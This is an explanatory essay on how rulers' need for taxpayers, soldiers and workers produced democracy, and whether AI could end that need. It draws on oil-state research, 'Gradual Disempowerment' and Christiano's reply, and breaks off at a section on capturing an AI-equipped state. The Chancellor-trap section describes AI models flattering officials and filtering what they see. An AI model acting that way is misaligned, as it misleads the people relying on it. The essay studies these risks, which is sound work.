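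The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why a ruler who cares only about money might still prefer to bargain. People pay taxes more willingly if they think the ruler will keep his promises and that their neighbours are paying too. She called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", because the ruler still punishes people who refuse. Suppose a king demands 20 from each of 1,000 households and spends 8 per household on collectors and soldiers, leaving him 12,000. If an assembly agrees to a tax of 15 that costs 1 per household to collect, he keeps 14,000. In Levi's comparison of medieval England and France, English kings were in a weaker bargaining position and conceded more, but the Parliament that resulted eventually helped them to raise taxes.

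Bargaining over taxes mostly protects people whose consent is worth making concessions for. The English Parliament controlled taxation for centuries while representing a small minority of the population. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reports mixed evidence from the modern Middle East. One study it cites found that Jordan faced more pressure for political representation after its foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But another scholar, John Waterbury, saw little evidence that taxes in the region had led people to demand accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, without producing pressure for democracy.

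### Soldiers

A conscript who does not want to fight can desert, surrender or do as little as possible. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued that this gave ordinary men leverage once armies relied on mass conscription. A ruling elite facing a foreign enemy can promise its soldiers a share of the country's wealth after the war. But it has little reason to pay once the enemy has gone, and soldiers who expect to be cheated will not fight hard. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can vote for the reward themselves.

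In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. An elite facing a weak threat does not need to offer anything, while a very severe threat makes the elite's promises credible without the vote.

The timing of some reforms fits this argument. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men and many women over 30 in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting men for the Vietnam War before they were old enough to vote.

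Rulers have not always needed mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century because governments could use them to move and supply troops. It also found that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. If soldiers' leverage comes from their numbers, it has long depended on technology.

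But their study measures the size of armies, and a large army need not lead to democracy. Prussia introduced universal military service in 1814, yet from 1849 to 1918 it elected its lower house under a system that gave much more weight to the votes of the rich. The Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of men in the Second World War and remained a dictatorship for more than four decades afterwards. Both states could punish deserters and appeal to patriotism, so they did not have to grant political rights in return for military service.

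### Skilled workers

An employer can replace a striking labourer more easily than a striking engineer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Ross cites, argued that economic development makes democracy more likely partly for this reason. As workers become more specialised, they get used to thinking for themselves, and their skills give them more bargaining power against elites. Better education also helps them organise.

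Strikes have sometimes won political rights directly. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament to give all adult men the vote, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes. In Poland, striking shipyard workers forced the Communist government to recognise the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980. The government imposed martial law and banned the union soon afterwards, but after another wave of strikes in 1988 it agreed to negotiate, and Solidarity won the partly free elections of 1989. The government had depended on these workers throughout the decade, but by the end of it was less willing to use force and less able to expect Soviet help.

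Skilled labour could also lead to democracy without strikes. *Lectures 8 and 9. Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2024) mentions a theory that elites extended the vote because it suited their investments in an educated workforce. If so, workers gained because their skills made other people richer, and they would still be hurt if those skills lost value.

### Whose support does a leader need?

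Taxes, armies and strikes affect a leader through the people who can remove him. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues defined two such groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. He can divide it among his winning coalition, or spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to everyone in the country. If his coalition has 10 members, he can give each of them 10, and they prefer the money. If it has 10,000 members, each would get only 0.01, and they prefer the water. At 100 members, they value the two options equally. A leader with a large coalition may be no kinder than a dictator, and provides the public good to the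 whole country only because buying the coalition's support with private payments would be too expensive.

The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters, because it affects how easily a leader can replace his supporters. Suppose a challenger offers each member of a coalition of 10 the full 10 for one year if they change sides. After that, he will choose his coalition at random from the selectorate. A supporter who defects therefore keeps his place with probability W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. If supporters value each year at 90% of the year before, the current leader can keep them by paying 1/(1 − 0.9W/S) a year. This is a simplified version of the theory, but it shows how the ratio works:

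| Size of selectorate | Chance that a defector keeps his place | Payment to each supporter | Amount the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | 91% | 5.5 | 45 |
| **20** | 50% | 1.8 | 82 |
| **1,000** | 1% | 1.0 | 90 |

A leader can therefore steal the most when he needs few supporters and many people could replace them. A dictator who lets every adult vote in rigged elections is in that position. Giving more people a formal vote makes his supporters easier to replace unless it also increases the number of supporters he needs.

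The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that countries with larger winning coalitions had better policies on many measures. But in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that the tests did not properly control for other features of democracy, and that most of the results disappeared with proper controls. It is hard to measure how many people a dictator needs, and coalition size tends to rise with free speech, competitive elections and independent courts.

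### Why a threat of revolt might lead to votes

Selectorate theory explains what leaders do with a coalition of a given size, but not why they would let it grow. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. Giving money to the poor would not have been enough, because the elites could stop paying once the danger had passed.

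Acemoglu's lectures set out a model of this argument. A rich minority receives a share θ of all income and sets taxes. The poor majority cannot vote, and in most years they cannot organise a revolt either. When they can, a revolt always succeeds and the poor take everything, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's output. The poor receive 1 − θ if nothing changes and 1 − μ after a revolt. So in a year when they can revolt, they prefer it to a future without any redistribution if

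θ > μ.

If the rich receive 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 45% of output, for example, revolt raises the income of the poor from 40 to 55 out of an original 100. If it would destroy 70%, they would be left with only 30, and the rich could safely ignore them. (The letters mean different things in Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where θ measures the share belonging to the poor and μ the share of output that survives the year of a revolt.)

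The rich would lose everything in a revolt, so they want to prevent one. Suppose the highest tax that the poor would choose raises the poor's income from 40 to 60 a year, and a revolt would give them 55 a year. If the rich could promise to pay the tax every year, the poor would not revolt. But suppose the poor can organise only about one year in ten. In the other years, the rich have no reason to pay. If the poor value each year at 90% of the one before, getting 60 in years when they can organise and 40 in all others is worth an average of only 43.8 a year to them, so they would rather revolt.

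The vote makes the promise credible because it gives the poor majority lasting control of the tax rate. They then get 60 every year, including years in which they could not organise a revolt. If revolt were possible nine years in ten, the rich could avoid extending the vote, because regular payments would then be worth 58.2 a year to the poor. An unusual result of the model is that a constant threat of revolt may produce welfare payments without democracy, while a rare one may produce the vote.

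The poor could also punish broken promises by revolting at the next opportunity, which gives the rich a reason to pay something even in years when revolt is not an immediate threat. Acemoglu shows that this allows more redistribution without democracy, but that the rich still cannot credibly promise everything the poor might want.

Repression matters more. Democracy in the example costs the rich at least 20 a year. Suppose they could instead prevent any revolt by spending half their income, or 30, on repression in dangerous years. Averaged the same way, that would cost only 5.7 a year, so they would choose repression. In the model, democracy emerges only if promises of redistribution without it would not be credible and repression is expensive enough. Cheaper repression can therefore prevent democracy even if the poor are as angry and well organised as before.

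Acemoglu expects democracy to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality. If the rich have only a small share of income, the poor would gain too little from a revolt to justify the damage. If the rich have a very large share, a democratic majority would tax them so heavily that they prefer repression. Even where democracy emerges, it may not last, because the rich can mount a coup. In Argentina, universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, and Acemoglu and Robinson count coups against democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

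Some European history fits the model well. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that after revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms. Their rulers may have feared revolutions at home. But news of a revolution also spreads ideas about how a country should be governed, so the reforms could have had more than one cause.

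The model's account of what voters do with their power has less support. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that democracies raise more tax revenue, but that democracy has little or no effect on inequality. Middle-class voters may keep most of the benefits, or rich people may find other ways to influence policy.

### States that live on oil

Oil helps test these theories because it can pay for a government without much work from most of the population. A state that relies mainly on such income is called a rentier state. Ross described three ways oil might prevent democracy. A government could use the money to keep taxes low and buy support. It could spend more on its security forces, as the Republic of Congo did in the 1990s when it used an oil boom to build up its army and train a presidential guard. Or oil could make a country richer without giving its people the education and specialised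 jobs that help them organise.

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. States whose fuel exports were larger by 10% of GDP scored about 0.35 points lower, after he allowed for income, the share of Muslims in the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), each state's score five years earlier, and worldwide changes over time. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, and the result also held outside the Middle East.

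The weakness of this approach is that oil states may differ from other states in ways researchers cannot measure. One solution is to include country fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between countries and leave only changes within each one. When Ross tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this objection. Using data going back as far as 1800, they examined how democracy changed within countries as resource income changed. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. In larger statistical tests with fixed effects, covering up to 163 countries, they also found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic.

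Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the long period hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study. Oil could hardly have freed rulers from depending on their people while most of the money went to companies abroad. Much of the older data was also uninformative, since no country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918.

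Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person. With a $500 cutoff, the ratio was five to one. Oil still had a negative effect after about 1980 when they included country fixed effects, so permanent differences between countries could not explain the effect.

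They also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo had interpreted their country histories. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, but other countries became much more democratic over the same period, so the oil states' gains don't show that oil was harmless. Similarly, a patient who improves slightly after taking a drug might have improved more without it, and the only way to find out is to look at similar patients who did not take it.

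Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because their explanation fits both the lack of an effect before the 1970s and its appearance afterwards. Their evidence for the cause is less direct. They lacked reliable data on when each government took control of its oil, and they acknowledged that they could not prove that state control protected dictators from the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s. The size of the effect also depends on the date of the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

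Norway shows why oil does not always have this effect. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found large oil fields in the North Sea. Its voters, courts, unions and newspapers could influence what the government did with the oil money. The government kept heavy taxes on wages and consumer spending, and it saved much of its oil income in a public fund.

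Saudi Arabia's royal family already ruled without an elected parliament when oil production began in 1938. It used oil money to provide public jobs and services while charging citizens no income tax on their wages, and it has imprisoned critics. The country still needs many workers, but foreigners hold most private-sector jobs, and the government can deport them if they cause trouble. So a state can depend heavily on labour without giving its own citizens much leverage.

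The contrast between the two countries suggests that oil is much more dangerous to people who do not yet have political rights. Andersen and Ross make a similar point, citing other research that found oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on existing democracies.

### When rulers needed people but did not answer to them

Governments also provided public goods long before most people could vote. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that in 33 European and Latin American countries, central governments first intervened in primary education an average of 107 years before the country became a democracy. Across a larger set of countries that eventually democratised, about 70% of children were already in primary school just before the first transition to democracy. Democracy did expand primary schooling in countries where most children had lacked it, but these were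 only about a quarter of the countries that democratised.

This fits poorly with the theory that leaders provide public goods only when they need a large coalition. Autocrats had other reasons to build schools. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, and France passed its first national law on primary education in 1833. In both countries, elites wanted schools to teach children to be loyal, pay their taxes and fight for the state. *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies*, which discusses Paglayan's book on this history, links investment in schools to periods when elites feared mass violence and the breakdown of social order.

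In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites respond to the fear of rebellion by redistributing money, using force or extending the vote. Schooling gave rulers another option, raising children who would be less likely to rebel. Paglayan's evidence therefore supports the idea that rulers invest in people they need or fear, but not the idea that rulers must then answer to those people.

Needing workers can even make rulers more brutal. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that when land is plentiful and labour scarce, landowners have a strong reason to stop workers from leaving. The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. Over the following centuries, serfdom declined in western Europe as peasants won better terms or moved away. Further east, landlords and governments tied peasants more tightly to the land. Labour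 was valuable in both regions, but peasants benefited only where lords could not stop them from leaving.

The largest dictatorships had similar needs. In the late 1950s, China's Communist government relied on hundreds of millions of peasants for grain, labour and soldiers. It took so much grain from them that tens of millions died in the famine of 1959–61, yet it remained in power. Together the peasants could have brought the state down, but they lived in isolated villages and faced the coordination problem that Weingast described. That problem can make a very large population weaker as a group even though the state needs it more.

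### How much does dependence explain?

Ideas and institutions had some influence of their own. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a large petition campaign, although women did not serve in the army and were not threatening revolution. India adopted universal adult suffrage in 1950, when most of its people were poor, could not read and paid no income tax. Mass refusal to cooperate had helped end British rule, so rulers' material dependence on the population is part of the explanation. But the Congress party had already promised universal suffrage in 1931, and its leaders kept the promise even though a narrower electorate would have been easier to manage.

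Acemoglu doubts that countries became democratic simply because their leaders became more enlightened, since most democratisation happened during social conflict and enlightenment does not explain its timing. This is a good reason to reject ideas as a complete explanation, but ideas also affected what people demanded during those conflicts. A crowd that can frighten a government might ask for cheaper bread, a new king or the right to vote.

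Institutions can also fail when the people they are meant to protect have too little power to defend them. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, but white landowners and their allies used violence, fraud and new laws to take it away in practice. Acemoglu and Robinson model how this can happen. When citizens gain formal power, members of the elite spend more on lobbying, bribery or force. In the simplest version, they spend just enough to keep the same chance of getting their way. If there are limits on what the elite can buy, democracy does make a difference to the outcome.

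No study gives a reliable figure for how much of accountability comes from material dependence. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, or perhaps 4.5% if only dictatorships are affected. These figures are small, but they cover only one source of government income. They also give little weight to countries whose oil income barely changed, even if oil has kept their rulers in power for decades.

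Rulers' dependence on their people seems to explain why they made concessions better than why those concessions lasted. It gave people leverage when they could organise, when they were hard to replace and when repression was expensive. Elections, courts and habits of obeying the law then protected people when they had less leverage, as in Norway after it found oil. But Norway's government still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. Every state so far has needed its people for at least some of these things, so history cannot show whether democratic institutions would survive in a state that needed them for none.

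## Would AI free states from needing their people?

A government that could rely on machines for its revenue, officials and soldiers would be the first with no practical need for its population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could produce such governments without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems. This could happen without anyone wanting it, if each ministry, company and army kept replacing people with AI wherever AI was cheaper or better at the work.

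### How the dependence could end

Citizens influence a state deliberately when they vote, and without trying when they work, pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because every state so far has had it.

Taxes are the simplest example. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30% and pays 12 for a training course that raises a worker's pay by 20 a year. The state collects an extra 6 a year in tax, so it gets its money back in two years. If AI can do the same job more cheaply, the course raises nobody's pay and the state loses its 12. As the profits of AI companies replace wages in the tax base, a government gains more revenue from spending on power stations and data centres than on schools and clinics.

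Soldiers and police officers protect a government, but they also limit what it can do, because any of them can refuse an order and they may mutiny if it mistreats the groups they come from. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow large enough to threaten it.

Officials and judges have a similar influence, because they use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI systems might apply laws more consistently, including cruel ones. If AI also drafted the laws, they could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

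Governments would have good reasons to automate all this work. Software may cost less than civil servants. It doesn't take bribes, and it doesn't build its own power base if its operators can control it. A government that didn't automate could fall behind its rivals.

Elections would continue, and voters could still remove politicians. But politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and they would lose less by ignoring the public or cutting back civil liberties. Life might be comfortable at this stage, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so many people might not object. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state pursues only its own survival and treats human involvement as a security risk.

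Redistribution could make this problem worse. If AI took most people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its people when it had fewer reasons to serve them.

Their argument is better at explaining why a government's incentives would change than what the government would do. They treat public education as a response to the state's need for its citizens, for example, although many rulers built schools to make children obedient. The argument also requires automation to go very far. An army that automates 90% of its posts still needs the people in the other 10%, and each of them may be harder to replace than before. But those people could use their leverage to get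 better treatment only for themselves, as a dictator's generals do.

### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. It uses the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when AI does people's work and the first reason disappears. Like oil, advanced AI takes a great deal of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and could fund a government that collects little tax from wages.

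Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs engineers, clerks and soldiers, whom AI and robots could replace. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. A government that lived on AI would not have that reason. Saudi Arabia, for example, has been trying to develop other industries through its Vision 2030 plan, and has changed its treatment of women at the same time.

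The curse would affect companies as well as states. Technology firms have offered high salaries and free meals because skilled programmers were hard to find, and they would have no reason to do so if AI could write the code. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho extends this to the relationship between rich and poor. He argues that elites who no longer needed workers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income. He presents this as a possible catastrophe, not the most likely future.

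The comparison with oil fails in several ways. An oil state can neglect its people because it sells to people elsewhere. If AI took away most people's incomes everywhere, companies would lose most of their customers. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of AI, land and energy could trade with each other and produce whatever they wanted, such as rockets to Mars. That is possible, but it would be a much bigger change than any oil state has gone through.

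AI also differs from oil in who owns it. Since the 1970s, governments of oil-producing countries have taken most of the profits from their oil. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax those companies to get a share of the profits. If three companies provided most of its revenue, the government would still depend on others, but they would be a few executives rather than millions of taxpayers.

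AI may also be less profitable to own than oil. Unlike oil, an AI model can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. If many companies offered similar models, competition would push down prices, and users would get much of the benefit. Carvalho's prediction that a few AI companies will dominate the economy depends on advanced AI remaining expensive and hard to imitate. But workers could lose their leverage even if AI were cheap, since cheap AI would replace them sooner.

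Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

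Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear for their own survival. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a dictator with advanced AI, who could detect nearly every serious threat. They are more hopeful about countries that are democratic before the money arrives. In a study they cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, is more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea in this respect, but Norway's government never stopped needing its citizens to work.

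### When would people revolt?

Fear of an uprising helped persuade elites to share power in the past, and AI could either increase or remove that fear. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor prefer a revolt to a future without redistribution if θ > μ, where θ is the rich minority's share of income and μ is the share of output that a revolt would destroy. Suppose that total income is 100 and the rich own the AI systems:

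| | θ | μ | Income of the poor without a revolt | Income of the poor after a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| **AI replaces workers** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| **AI also replaces police** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 |

When AI replaces workers, revolt becomes attractive and the rich have more reason to make concessions. When it also replaces the police, the threat of revolt disappears, even though the poor are just as badly off. So a fall in labour's share of income does not by itself determine whether ordinary people gain or lose political power.

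The order of these changes matters. If workers lost their jobs ten years before the police did, they would have ten years to demand lasting rights. If a government automated its police first, workers might never have that opportunity.

Raising μ is a rough way to represent automated policing, since better policing mostly makes a revolt more likely to fail. The model assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that the poor end up with nothing if it fails. They then prefer to revolt if

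q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

With θ at 0.8 and μ at 0.5, a revolt is a threat only if its chance of success, q, is more than 40%. A police force that cut that chance from 60% to 30% would therefore remove the threat without making a revolt any more destructive.

AI could also lower μ, the economic damage a revolution does. A revolution in an industrial economy does a lot of damage partly because managers and engineers flee or refuse to work. If machines ran the factories and obeyed whoever held the controls, the new government could keep production going. The owners might respond by making sure they could shut the machines down remotely, which would raise μ again.

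### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local authorities bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, to government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. Among almost three million contracts, it identified 28,023 between AI firms and police or other security agencies.

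Places that had unrest bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following three months. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, since bad weather can keep protesters at home but is unlikely to affect police purchases in other ways. They got similar results when they looked only at differences in unrest explained by weather.

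Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it works. The study instead looked at what happened when the weather was good for protests. Good weather increased unrest less in places where security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, which suggests that police use of the technology, rather than local wealth or enthusiasm for AI, explains the difference.

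One objection is that police with better technology might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the study's counts were close to those from other sources, including Radio Free Asia. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. The data also ends in 2020, before the current generation of AI systems.

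Police agencies that bought more AI hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards more skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the agencies still needed people to run the systems.

Political control also helped the AI industry. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore suggest that AI strengthens the regime while the regime's purchases improve the AI. They do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

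*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years when they faced unrest at home.

A government could also try to persuade people not to resist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Getting a donation is much easier than making people accept the loss of their rights, and opposition groups could use the same systems. A government would have a bigger advantage if it controlled which AI systems people could use.

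### Jobs and taxes in 2026

Workers in 2026 are a long way from losing their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed around 60% for over a century. In their scenario, it gradually falls towards zero. Even if it fell by a percentage point every year, it would take 40 years to reach 20%.

Employment shows some signs of change among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their research at Stanford, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

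This fits a prediction by Drago and Laine, who expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone senior. We might see the same pattern if AI only changed how people start their careers, so it does not show that the rest of the prediction will come true. It is a serious problem if a few million young people can't find office jobs, but it doesn't make a government independent of its workforce.

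Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. The corporate tax share would have to almost triple to match even Norway's reliance on oil, and most corporate tax still comes from companies that employ many people.

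We can't tell from these figures how quickly labour's share could change. It could fall much faster than one point a year if companies could automate whole departments at once, or stay high for a long time if robots remained expensive or customers preferred to deal with people. But governments still have time to change their tax systems and constitutions while they need their citizens.

### Christiano's reply

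Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that human labour will probably have no real economic value in the long run. But he does not think ordinary people would then have to rely on the kindness of the powerful.

Christiano argues that states could own capital themselves, or tax it and spend the money on their citizens. If AI tripled an economy's output from 100 to 300 while wages fell from 60 to zero, the state could replace all the lost wages with a 20% tax on the owners' income. The owners would still have 240, six times the 40 they had before. Christiano acknowledges that current taxes on capital gains are inefficient and unlikely to raise much money, and that governments may not fix them until they have to. If governments fail to do so, most people's incomes could end up far below the average.

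Christiano mainly argues that voters would keep their formal power. He doubts that workers' 60% share of income is the main reason democracy survives in the United States. Many people have far more power than their physical importance would explain, and they often keep it for a long time. He also expects a democracy in which labour had no value to be more stable than past monarchies and dictatorships, because it would have an accepted way to replace its leaders and fewer rivals with a plausible claim to rule.

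How democracies treat retired people is some evidence for this view. Most retired people no longer work, and few could fight, but democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, partly because they vote. The example is imperfect because younger people expect to retire one day and may have parents to support, so a government that cut pensions would also anger many people it still needs.

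Christiano adds that the owners of AI would also depend on the law. A shareholder has little more than a legal title and the expectation that courts and police will defend it, while the state has legal command of the army and the power to tax. Defence contractors could in theory equip a private army today and overthrow the government, but this is not remotely practical, and Christiano expects governments to keep preventing it. If a billionaire started building thousands of automated tanks, the authorities would probably notice and intervene.

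He also thinks obedient AI could make formal control more effective. An elected government now has to work through thousands of officials, who may misunderstand its instructions or ignore them. AI systems that reliably did what their designers intended would do this less often. So a legislature that decided to tax AI companies might collect the money more easily.

Christiano does not think that AI makes the loss of democracy inevitable. He accepts that the possibility of revolution has helped keep governments in check, and that AI would make coups easier to organise because fewer people would have to take part. Armies would also find it harder to inspect AI systems than ordinary weapons. His answer is to replace the informal checks that people now provide with stronger formal ones, which he sees as a difficult problem for institutions.

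### Can rules survive without leverage?

Critics reply that institutions depend on mutual need, and would survive only out of habit once that need had gone. A government might postpone an election by six months, then ignore a court ruling or cut the basic income. Each time, officials would learn that they could break a rule without being punished. This fits Weingast's account of self-enforcing limits. A clear rule helps citizens all see when the government has broken it, but it doesn't restrain the government if they can't do anything that hurts it.

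AI companies' owners would have an obvious reason to oppose the basic income. The state would tax their companies and give the money to citizens, who would spend it on the companies' products. The owners would be better off keeping those products or trading them with each other. They would also have money for lobbying, and the state might need their AI systems more than it needed the public's approval.

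Christiano is right that owners depend on the law too, but they also have something the state needs. If the state seized an AI company, the company might be able to disable its systems, and if the company refused to pay taxes, the state could seize its data centres. Each therefore has a reason to keep its promises to the other. Citizens whose only source of power was the vote would have nothing similar to withhold.

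But the critics also assume too much when they treat everyone with power as a single group. Presidents, legislators, judges and company executives want different things, and any of them might defend an election if their rivals tried to cancel it. An election also lets them settle who is in charge without fighting. These reasons for keeping elections would remain even if people's labour lost its value, but only while several groups had real power, which AI could also change.

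The disagreement is therefore largely about who can give orders to the machines. Votes still matter if a legislature or court can stop an automated army that a president has misused, but a court can't make the army stop if it obeys only the president. Christiano's hope is most realistic if governments build legal control into these systems while they still need people to run them, since citizens will then have the leverage to insist on it.

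### The Chancellor trap

Even AI systems that obey every order could influence which orders officials give. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to make a decision, from *potestas*, the practical ability to process information and govern. An official can keep the right to decide while AI systems determine which facts the official sees and which options seem reasonable. Niu illustrates this with Chinese emperors who lost control to their own administrators.

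In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister so that he could govern directly. But no emperor could deal with all the reports that arrived from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each one. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write his own answer. Because approving it was much quicker than working through the whole problem himself, the secretaries' drafts usually became the emperor's decisions. A minister who receives hundreds of well-written AI drafts a week would be in much the same position.

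Controlling the order in which a ruler receives information can be just as powerful. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. If a report of famine arrived after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision. AI search tools also select a few documents from a large collection, and users can't see what the tools left out.

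Niu's third example is less convincing. In the third century BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later punished the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Niu compares this to how AI models tend to agree with their users' mistakes, because people reward agreeable answers during training. In both cases a ruler hears less of the truth. But Zhao Gao's officials were afraid of the chancellor, whereas an AI model flatters the person in charge, who could ask for a second opinion.

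Simple automated systems have already caused similar problems. To identify possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each case, but families marked as high-risk found it almost impossible to clear their names. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove they did not owe it. Both scandals eventually led to official inquiries, so the formal checks did work, but only after many people had suffered.

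Niu also looked for signs of the trap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If better digital administration hides mistakes, countries that improve their online public services should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The results gave some support to this prediction. When a country's online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. But the score had no clear effect on the rate of incidents.

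This is weak evidence. The main estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second test was significant but relied on only six countries. The incident database also includes failures by private companies, and it is not clear why a government's online services would conceal those. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe and accepts that it cannot rule out the more encouraging explanation that capable governments prevent more failures.

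A dictator might replace officials with AI because he does not trust them, and then find that he cannot check the AI's reports. Instead of thousands of officials, he would depend on the few people who maintain the system and decide what information it gives him.

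## How could a few people capture an AI-equipped state?

People who seize a state today need many others to help, or at least not interfere. Troops have to occupy the capital, other units have to remain in their barracks, and officials have to carry out the new ruler's orders. If machines did much of this work, a general, a company executive or an elected president could take control with far fewer people.

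### Why coups need so many people

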